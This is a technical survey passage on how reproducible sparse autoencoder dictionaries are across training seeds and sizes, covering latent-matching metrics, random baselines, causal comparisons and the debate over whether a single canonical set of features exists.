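Two SAEs can learn more similar dictionaries when they are initialised from the same random seed than when their seeds differ. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models, and reported good alignment. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team (personal communication) that every SAE in the collection had been initialised from the same seed, and they think the good alignment probably depends on this.

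If two SAEs of the same size are trained on adjacent layers with the same seed, latent 500 starts from the same vector in both. The activations of adjacent layers are similar, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to what it received. Training therefore tends to move both copies of latent 500 in similar ways, and they may well end up close together. With different seeds, another latent might have ended up there, or none. A latent that hardly fires may stay near its starting vector in both SAEs, and a matching procedure would count this as almost perfect agreement although neither copy has learned anything.

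The alignment between layers may not be an artefact, since similar activations could produce similar latents from any starting weights. Testing this would require retraining the SAEs for neighbouring layers with different seeds and repeating the matching. Until then, the Gemma Scope result is weak evidence about what independent runs would share. The same caution applies to any comparison of SAEs that began with the same weights because a script used its default seed, such as SAEs trained on a model before and after fine-tuning.

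### What the SAE studies varied

Most evidence on the reproducibility of SAEs comes from runs with different starting weights but the same data order. Paulo and Belrose say they used this design, and Gerasimov and colleagues appear to have used it too. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) seem to have used a single seed to set the starting weights and the data order. Paulo and Belrose cite that paper among earlier work that found ReLU SAEs stable across seeds. The table also includes the two studies of other networks that separated the sources of randomness.

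| Study | Networks | Starting weights | Data order | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | SAEs | Changed | Same | Not isolated |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | SAEs | Changed | Apparently the same | Not isolated |
| Braun and colleagues | SAEs | Changed | Apparently changed by the same seed | Not isolated |
| Summers and Dinneen | Image classifiers | Changed alone and with other sources | Changed alone and with other sources | Nondeterministic operations switched on alone |
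| Chang and colleagues | Language models | Changed alone and with data order | Changed alone and with starting weights | Same-seed reruns |

None of the SAE studies here changes only the data order or only the hardware. Comparisons of SAEs trained on different corpora don't isolate the effect of order, because they also change the text itself. The published overlaps may therefore be higher than the overlap between two fully unseeded runs, which would differ in their starting weights, data order and possibly the documents they saw.

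The overstatement may be small. If SAEs are as unstable as the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, changing the data order as well as the starting weights adds almost no variation. Chang and colleagues tested this directly for language models by comparing which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) worked on each model. Pairs whose pretraining shared neither starting weights nor data order had a correlation of 0.823. Pairs that shared only one of the two had a correlation of 0.822, whichever one it was. Models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in later safety training reached about 0.985.

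Those experiments measured the behaviour of whole networks, though, and two classifiers can disagree about images for reasons that don't apply to a dictionary of vectors. If Paulo and Belrose are right about Gemma Scope, a shared initialisation has a more lasting effect on SAEs than on the language models. In that case, a shared data order might also have a lasting effect, which would make the published overlaps too high by an unknown amount.

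The missing experiment would be small by the field's standards. Using one model and one set of stored activations, a researcher could turn on deterministic operations and train SAEs with every combination of same or different starting weights and same or different data order. Turning deterministic operations off and repeating the runs that share both would measure the effect of hardware nondeterminism on a single type of GPU. Another set of runs on a different type of GPU would show whether changing the hardware adds further differences.

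## How two dictionaries are compared

To measure how much a new seed or a different GPU changes a dictionary, researchers score how similar two dictionaries are. They do this in several ways, which can give quite different results. The methods that need the least compute compare only the weights of the two SAEs. Others run both SAEs on the same text and compare when the latents fire, or delete latents and compare the effects on the model's output.

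### When two vectors count as a match

Most comparisons start from the decoder vectors. If $a_i$ is a decoder vector in dictionary A and $b_j$ is one in dictionary B, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a_i, b_j) = \frac{\langle a_i, b_j\rangle}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

Many studies count two latents as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, and only 49 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Matching at 0.7 also isn't transitive. If $b$ lies midway between two perpendicular vectors $a$ and $c$, it is 45 degrees from each and matches both. Latents from two different runs can therefore match the same latent in a third run even when they are perpendicular to each other.

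When Gerasimov and colleagues made the threshold stricter, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every SAE type they tried, but the types' ranking by stability did not change. Claims that one type is more stable than another are therefore safer than claims that a given percentage of latents is stable.

Studies also differ in how they treat opposite directions. Song and colleagues take the absolute value of the cosine, so a vector and its exact opposite count as identical. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign. Suppose dictionary A contains the perpendicular vectors $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and dictionary B contains the same two vectors rotated by 135 degrees:

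$$b_1 = (-0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad b_2 = (-0.71,\ -0.71)$$

Every vector in A has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71 to every vector in B, so both latents match and the overlap is 100 percent. With signed cosine, neither vector matches its own rotated copy, because both similarities are −0.71. However, $a_2$ still matches $b_1$, which lies 45 degrees away, while $a_1$ has no match, so the overlap is 50 percent.

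Signed cosine similarity seems a better choice for SAEs than its absolute value. The absolute value suits older kinds of dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative, so flipping the signs of both a vector and its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In the SAEs discussed here, activations are never negative, so a latent with the opposite decoder vector pushes the reconstruction in the opposite direction. The choice makes little practical difference if nearly opposite pairs are rare in real dictionaries, which they may be.

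### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest score for whole dictionaries is the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each latent in A, a researcher finds the most similar latent in B, and then averages over the $n$ latents in A:

$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Several latents in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. If A has two latents with cosines of 0.90 and 0.85 to $b_1$, and only 0.10 and 0.20 to $b_2$, the score is 0.875, even though neither resembles $b_2$. Swapping A and B can also change the score, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* averages the two directions.

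Hungarian matching gives each latent in A its own partner in B and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, the best pairing has cosines of 0.90 and 0.20, which average 0.55. The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) that Song and colleagues propose is this average, taken with absolute cosines:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

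Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over every pair of runs. Computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, and one comparison of dictionaries with 65,536 latents took them a few hours on a multi-core processor.

Because every latent must have a partner, latents without a real counterpart are paired with whatever is left over. The Supreme Court latent's partner, latent 6,024, was not necessarily the closest latent to it in the other SAE, since a closer one may have been paired with a different latent.

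Nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching mostly agree about which latents have a match. Gerasimov and colleagues used both methods and found that 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one were matched by both (an intersection over union of 0.978). Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the share of latents in common hardly changed when they used nearest neighbours instead of Hungarian matching. Most latents had the same partner either way, and where the nearest neighbour was closer than the Hungarian partner, Hungarian matching had paired that neighbour with another latent.

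This makes nearest-neighbour matching, which takes less compute, acceptable for counting matches between SAEs of equal size. It is less reliable when one dictionary is much larger than the other, because several latents in the larger one may have the same nearest neighbour in the smaller one.

### From an average to a count

Neither average shows how the similarities are distributed. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, so all of them clear the 0.7 threshold, or that 70 percent of pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.33, so 30 percent of the latents have no match. Someone who wants to know whether a particular latent will reappear in another run needs to know which case applies. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a high PW-MCC can hide instability among rare latents, and they report similarity separately for latents that fire at different rates.

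Paulo and Belrose instead count shared latents. They run Hungarian matching once on the decoder vectors and again on the encoder vectors, giving pairings $\pi_{dec}$ and $\pi_{enc}$. A latent $i$ with decoder vector $d_i$ and encoder vector $e_i$ is shared if both pairings assign it the same partner $j$ and both similarities reach the threshold:

$$\pi_{dec}(i) = \pi_{enc}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7$$

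The 42 percent overlap from Pythia 160M follows this rule. The similarities in that comparison fell into a high cluster and a low one, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for pairs on which they disagreed.

The encoder condition matters because a decoder vector does not determine when its latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a decoder vector in the right direction while the paired encoder vector almost never produces an activation in the top $k$, so another latent fires instead. A comparison of decoder vectors would count such a latent as recovered, although it does almost nothing. The encoder condition reduces this risk, but two latents with similar encoder vectors can still fire at different times if their biases differ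 or if different latents compete with them for the top $k$ places.

A count from one pair of runs can't distinguish a latent that returns every time from one that returned by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. They choose one SAE as an anchor, train $N$ others with new seeds, and compute the fraction that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

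The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment on GPT-2, $N$ is 95, which keeps the standard error of each estimate to about 0.05 or less. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it reappears in at most 4. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the share of latents that have a match in another run, averaged over those runs. This average was about 0.75, but only about half of the latents in that setting were stable, so either number could be reported as the main result.

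With fewer runs, the test for stability is weaker. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) mostly trained three SAEs per setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. A latent that reappears 70 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of passing this test, but would almost never reappear 91 times out of 95. They repeated one setting with five SAEs to check that their conclusions did not depend on the number of runs.

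The percentage of latents that are stable depends on whether dead latents are counted. In SAEs with $k = 256$, Lim and colleagues found that 3.4 percent of all latents were stable, compared with about 16 percent of the latents that fired often enough to study.

The main studies combine these choices in different ways:

| Study | Pairing | Vectors compared | Cosine | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
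| Paulo and Belrose | One-to-one | Encoder and decoder | Signed | Share of latents above 0.7 on both |
| Song and colleagues | One-to-one | Decoder | Absolute | Average (PW-MCC) |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | Decoder | Signed | Reappearance probability at 0.7 |
| Lim and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | Decoder | Signed | Share with a match in every other run |
| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* | Both | Decoder, plus encoder for shared latents | Absolute | Average and two shares above 0.7 |
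| *PhysSAE* | One-to-one | Decoder | Signed | Mean, median and shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |

Two papers that report 80 percent and 42 percent may therefore disagree less than they appear to, even before accounting for differences in their models or SAEs.

All of these measures compare each latent with a single counterpart. Suppose the new SAE has two vectors on opposite sides of an old one, each 50 degrees from it. Their sum points in the old vector's direction, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with it, so every measure in the table that uses the 0.7 threshold would count the old latent as missing.

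### What chance alone would give

Two dictionaries of random vectors have an average similarity well above zero, because the best match is the largest of many candidates. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and in high dimensions its distribution is close to normal. The largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. So the expected best cosine among $n$ random vectors is about

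$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For GPT-2, with $d = 768$ and $n = 16{,}384$, this is about 0.16. For a larger model with $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 131{,}072$, it is about 0.08. The formula gives slightly high values, and a more exact calculation for GPT-2 gives about 0.14. Latent 12,314 and its assigned partner had a cosine of about 0.10 in 768 dimensions. A set of 32,768 random vectors would probably contain one closer to the latent than its partner was.

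Chance has a large effect on average similarity but hardly any on the number of latents that match at a cosine of 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the probability that two random vectors reach that cosine is less than $10^{-100}$, so random dictionaries would share no latents. Chance matters more in narrow layers. The average of about 0.35 in *PhysSAE* would be roughly twice the chance level in a layer of GPT-2's width, but random vectors would average roughly 0.4 with 512 latents in a 64-dimensional layer.

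In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu reports each similarity as a multiple of this baseline. Liu derives the baseline from the order statistics of random vectors (the distribution of the largest of many draws), and the predictions come within 0.03 percent of simulated values for dimensions between 128 and 1,024. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, for example, the average best cosine between SAEs eventually reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

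These multiples need care when the models differ in width. Liu's example has $d = 128$ and a baseline of about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. With GPT-2's baseline of 0.16, the same 0.73 would be about 4.6 times random, out of a possible 6.3. An alternative is to ask how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a score covers:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

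This gives 0.61 for Liu's example and 0.68 for GPT-2, which are much closer than 2.44 and 4.6.

The ICML 2026 workshops also list *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*. The two abstracts are identical, so the papers should count as one piece of evidence. Liu's paper has a different abstract but uses the same kind of baseline and reports a similar finding about slow convergence, so the three listings appear to describe one line of work rather than independent confirmations.

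The protocol in the shared abstract gives each measure its own random baseline, because chance affects them differently. For instance, one-to-one matching lowers the chance score by preventing two latents from sharing a neighbour, while absolute cosines raise it by counting opposite directions as similar. The protocol also checks decoder similarity against activations, overlap in firing, causal tests and synthetic data with known features. It recommends reporting these results together with reconstruction, since no single number is sufficient.

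Comparison with random vectors can rule out chance as the explanation for a high similarity score, but not other causes. When Liu's training code restarted dead latents, the average similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the training dynamics rather than learned structure. Both runs may have restarted latents on similar inputs, which would make the vectors alike before either SAE had learned much from those inputs. Random vectors would still be far apart, so comparison with them would make the similarity look like learned structure.

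Lim and colleagues use a baseline that preserves more of the dictionary's structure. They apply a random rotation to one whole dictionary, which preserves the angles between its vectors but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached 0.7, which shows that dense packing alone does not produce matches. In another check, they set a separate threshold for each value of $k$, at the 95th percentile of the best similarities to a few randomly chosen latents. For $k = 256$, this raised the share of matches from 1.0–4.4 percent to 12.6–15 percent. For smaller values of $k$, the share was 65.7–83.5 percent, so the fixed threshold does not explain the gap between $k = 256$ and smaller values.

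### Why pairs of runs are not independent

Comparing nine SAEs in pairs gives 36 scores, but they are not independent, because each SAE belongs to eight pairs. If one SAE has trained badly, all eight of its scores will be low.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let the score for runs $i$ and $j$ be

$$s_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $u_i$ is the effect of run $i$ on all its scores, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise specific to the pair. If the variances of $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the average over all pairs of $N$ runs has variance

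$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N(N-1)}$$

If the runs account for all the variation, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is zero. Treating the pairs as independent would then give a variance of $4\sigma_u^2/(N(N-1))$, which is too small by a factor of $N-1$. With nine runs, the true standard error would be about 2.8 times the calculated one. Leaving out or resampling whole runs, with all their pairs, gives a better estimate than leaving out or resampling single pairs.

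Reappearance probabilities avoid part of this problem. Once the anchor is fixed, the other runs are independent of one another, and the number of matches for one latent follows a binomial distribution. The results still depend on the anchor, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeat their main measurement with five different anchors.

### The test on a randomly initialised GPT-2

Random vectors are a weak baseline, because SAEs might agree for reasons unrelated to what the language model learned. For example, word frequencies and the model's architecture shape the activations even in an untrained model.

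Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same procedure as for the trained GPT-2. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Across a wide range of thresholds, most latents from the random GPT-2 were unstable and the share of stable ones was much smaller, while the SAEs from the trained GPT-2 had a large stable group.

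Automatic explanations did not separate the two cases nearly as well, because latents from the random GPT-2 could still get high detection scores. Heap et al. had already found the same weakness with SAEs trained on other random transformers, whose explanation scores were surprisingly close to those for trained models. This is plausible because even a random network gives different words different activation vectors, so a latent can fire on one word, and be easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

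*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained language model but freezes or restricts part of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder vectors at their random starting values, another fixes the encoder, and a third lets the decoder vectors move only slightly. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a causal editing test, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If researchers trained two SAEs with frozen decoders from different seeds, the decoder vectors would match only at chance level. Comparing SAEs across seeds can therefore reveal a difference that these scores don't show.

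The random GPT-2 result is strong evidence that stable latents depend on something the model learned, but it doesn't show that each stable latent is a unit of the model's computation. Training changes the whole distribution of activations, and some of those changes could make a dictionary easier to recover without making its individual vectors meaningful.

### Comparing what latents do

Instead of comparing weights, a researcher can run both SAEs on the same tokens and compare the activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines activation similarity for latents with activations $z_j$ and $z_k$ as

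$$\rho_{act}(j, k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if one is always the same positive multiple of the other. The paper proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Two latents may add the same direction on entirely different tokens, or fire on the same tokens and add different directions.

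In trained SAEs, though, the two kinds of similarity usually go together when the vectors are close. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2. For pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87. They used decoder cosine for their main analysis because it takes less compute and reflects the latent's effect on the reconstruction. Because they compared SAEs of different sizes, their result is only indirect evidence about seeds.

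Lim and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing activations. For stable latents at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of the best match in another run. The correlation was at most 0.03 for the second-best match and for the nearest neighbour within the same dictionary. The threshold evidently did not admit the wrong latent in these cases, although it allows an angle of 45.6 degrees and could easily have done so. The result is weaker evidence about latents that failed the threshold, which may still have had a counterpart that fired on the same tokens.

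Early in training, agreement between two dictionaries' decoder vectors may not mean that their activations and function agree equally well. In the experiments behind *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, agreement in activations and function lagged behind. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a different way to compute the activations, so it reports the consistency of the activations as well as that of the dictionary vectors.

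Latents can also be compared, more roughly, by their explanations. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both latents in a pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Across 20 sampled pairs per group, the average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58, 4.12 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.71 for the least similar group. This trend supports using cosine, but the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is the right threshold.

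Latents that fire together may still affect the model differently. To compare their effects, a researcher can ablate a latent, which means removing its contribution from the activation, and record how the output changes. Removing latent $j$ changes the activation by $-z_j d_j$. If $J$ is the matrix that approximates how small changes at this layer affect the output, the output changes by about $-z_j J d_j$. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares these changes for two latents. If $J$ is the same for every token, the similarity of the effects is

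$$s_{caus}(j, k) = \rho_{act}(j, k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

Since a cosine is at most 1 in size, the causal similarity can't exceed the activation similarity. Two latents that never fire together have no causal similarity in this sense, even if their decoder vectors are identical. Decoder cosine can also understate or overstate how similar two latents' effects are, because later layers may respond very little to the part in which the vectors differ, or may amplify a small difference. In a real transformer $J$ varies from token to token, and removing a latent may be too large a change for the approximation, so actual ablations are still necessary.

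Experiments suggest that decoder cosine is an imperfect guide to the effects of ablating a latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a correlation of 0.657 between a latent's cosine to a target direction and the specificity of its ablation effects, using latents from two SAEs. This leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests pairs of latents from different seeds by comparing how ablating each one changes the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share beside the share with a high decoder cosine. To decide which pairs to test, it suggests checking the error at the SAE's own layer, which takes less compute.

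A substitution test is more demanding. It removes the old latent's contribution and inserts that of its proposed counterpart, so the activation becomes

$$h' = h - z_j d_j + z'_k d'_k$$

If replacing a latent with its counterpart from the other dictionary hardly changes the model's output, the counterpart can substitute for the original. This test is informative only on tokens where removing the original without a replacement would noticeably change the output. On other tokens, even a useless or dead counterpart would pass.

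*Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission on OpenReview, uses both ablation effects and substitution to evaluate matching methods, according to Gerasimov and colleagues. The methods include cosine matching and optimal transport, which can divide one latent's weight among several partners. Such a benchmark could show whether the matching rule matters more for the model's behaviour than the intersection over union of 0.978 suggests. That figure measures agreement between two rules that both rely on decoder cosine, so both could choose the same wrong partners.

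## The view that there is no single correct dictionary

A low similarity score shows that two dictionaries differ, but not that either is wrong. Paulo and Belrose think both can be useful. Their experiments test the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers check safety properties, such as whether the model never lies. This hope seems to depend on a network having one objective decomposition into features that an SAE can find. If that were true, the SAE's starting weights should matter little. Paulo and Belrose propose instead that finding features means looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further.

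*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect several good dictionaries. A model may represent some concepts as positions on a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of as separate directions. For example, it might represent the time of year as a point on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with a few vectors, each covering one arc. Rotating all the vectors ten degrees around the circle may produce a set that covers it just as well.

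The two sets can even have exactly the same loss. Let $R$ be a rotation that leaves the distribution of activations unchanged. If we rotate both the encoder and the decoder vectors by $R$, and leave out the decoder bias for simplicity, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|h - RW_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}R^{\top}h + b_{enc})\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|R^{\top}h - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}R^{\top}h + b_{enc})\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|h - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})\|^2$$

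The left-hand equality holds because rotation preserves length, and the right-hand one because $R^{\top}h$ has the same distribution as $h$. Rotation doesn't change sparsity either, so the two sets have the same training loss. This argument requires the distribution of $h$ to be rotationally symmetric. If the activations sit at only twelve points on the circle, one per month, and the SAE has a vector for each, then rotating the vectors by ten degrees makes the reconstruction worse.

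*PhysSAE* also interprets the low similarity between its dictionaries as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions". Low similarity alone can't establish this, because two dictionaries that had both failed to find the right features would be dissimilar too.

### What two runs share, and what nine runs share

The 42 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose report comes from SAEs trained on the output of Pythia 160M's sixth MLP, the feedforward part of a layer. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30 percent. The training text and dictionary size differed as well as the model, so the lower figure doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features.

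These figures appear in both the January 2025 preprint and the final ICLR 2026 paper. A blog post on the same work by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gives 53 percent for Pythia, apparently with the same setup and matching rule. Neither version of the paper explains the difference. The final paper omits the preprint's remark that close to 60 percent of learned features could depend on the seed.

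Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, again changing only the starting weights, and matched all 36 pairs. They used each SAE in turn as a base and counted the latents that had no match in any of the others. They also did this for every smaller group of SAEs, to see how the unmatched share falls as runs are added. With all nine runs, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one. If $u(k)$ is the unmatched share with $k$ runs, a curve of the form

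$$u(k) \approx a k^{-b} + c$$

fitted significantly better with the constant $c$ than without it. The fitted curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never find a counterpart, however many SAEs one trained.

The 35 percent also shows that some latents are far more reproducible than others. If each latent had an independent 42 percent chance of a match in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 percent, would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. Some latents must therefore return almost every time and others almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this split directly in their 96 runs on GPT-2, where few latents had a mid-range probability of reappearing.

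Firing frequency partly explains which latents recur across seeds. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent fired over 10 million tokens. The most frequent latents tended to have a counterpart in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none. In between, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that every run had found, so rarity can't explain why they were unmatched. EleutherAI's blog post suggests feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for words that begin with L might stop firing on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent already covers that word. If different words are absorbed in different runs, the runs' latents will differ. The final paper casts some doubt on this explanation, since absorption gets worse with longer training whereas the overlap between seeds improves.

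Overlap was lower between wider dictionaries. Even under a looser rule in the blog post, which counts a latent as shared whenever the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner, however dissimilar the vectors are, more than 30 percent of latents differed at a width of 131,000. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Undertraining may explain some of this divergence, because they trained SAEs of every width on the same amount of text, which leaves fewer examples for each latent in a wider dictionary. Overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

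Unmatched latents can still have good explanations. Latent 21,463 of one Pythia SAE responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal documents, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.91. Its partner in the other SAE, latent 3,361, had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27. The partner's explanation concerned punctuation and short connecting words, and scored 0.46, slightly below chance. A researcher who trained only the other SAE could therefore have missed a latent that looks meaningful. The pair is an extreme case, like the Supreme Court one, and on average, latents found by more runs also had better explanations.

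### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers can also get a different dictionary by changing its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that small SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic.

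To test completeness, they trained eight ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. They call this stitching. Let $r = h - \hat{h}$ be the part of an activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding a latent with activation $z$ and a decoder vector $d$ of length one changes the squared error by

$$\|r - zd\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = z^2 - 2z\langle r, d\rangle$$

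Adding the latent lowers the average error over tokens only if the smaller SAE is missing more than half of what the latent contributes along $d$. Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. If the smaller SAE already covers that direction, adding the latent duplicates that information and raises the error. They call these latents reconstruction latents, and use them to replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

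Trying every combination would take too much compute, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, adding latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold that worked was 0.4.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest counterparts among the smallest SAE's 768 latents had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent fired, the smallest SAE's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, and adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent.

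Larger SAEs also contained latents that each resembled several latents of a smaller one. The sparsity penalty could cause this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent and activate only one at a time, which is sparser but adds no new information.

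To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the explanations of such parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

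These decompositions are weaker evidence against atomic features than they may seem. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Even a perfect decomposition would not show that the model uses the parts separately, because a model could treat Einstein as a single unit and still place him near other scientists and other Germans. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so a different seed might divide the Einstein latent differently.

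Leask and colleagues present less evidence against uniqueness than Paulo and Belrose do. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their SAEs were mostly smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and used ReLU instead of TopK. The two papers are often cited together for the claim that SAEs find no canonical features, but the disagreement Leask and colleagues found between dictionaries comes from changing the dictionary's size. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, since no size was best on all their tests.

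### Whether disagreement shows that there is no true set

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's non-convex loss. This explains how runs can end up with different dictionaries, but not whether one of those dictionaries is closer to the truth.

Training runs can disagree whether or not there is a single correct answer, as a simpler algorithm, k-means clustering, shows. It divides data points into $k$ groups around movable centres, and its loss is non-convex, like that of a sparse autoencoder. If the data form three well-separated clusters, an unlucky start can leave one centre between two clusters while the other two centres split the third. Another seed may find all three clusters, so the runs disagree even though there is a correct answer. If the points instead fill a disc evenly, different seeds can divide the disc at different angles, and no angle is better than another.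 The amount of disagreement alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

An SAE latent with no match in another run could have two explanations. There may be many valid decompositions, so that the other run covers the same information with different vectors. Or the model may have a large set of real features, of which each run finds only some. Paulo and Belrose write that a single run is probably missing some interpretable features, which fits the second explanation better than their conclusion does.

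*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) builds on the idea that each SAE finds an incomplete sample of the features. One of its methods averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, which is equivalent to combining their dictionaries into one and dividing each latent's activation by the number of SAEs. Another method trains SAEs in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. In experiments on three language models, ensembles reconstructed the models' activations better than a single SAE with the same number of latents and comparable sparsity.

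Averaging the reconstructions from different runs should reduce error if the runs find different real features, but the reduction isn't strong evidence that they do. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Averaging can therefore help even if every run covers the same information. The comparison with a larger SAE is more informative, although the larger SAE may simply have been harder to train well.

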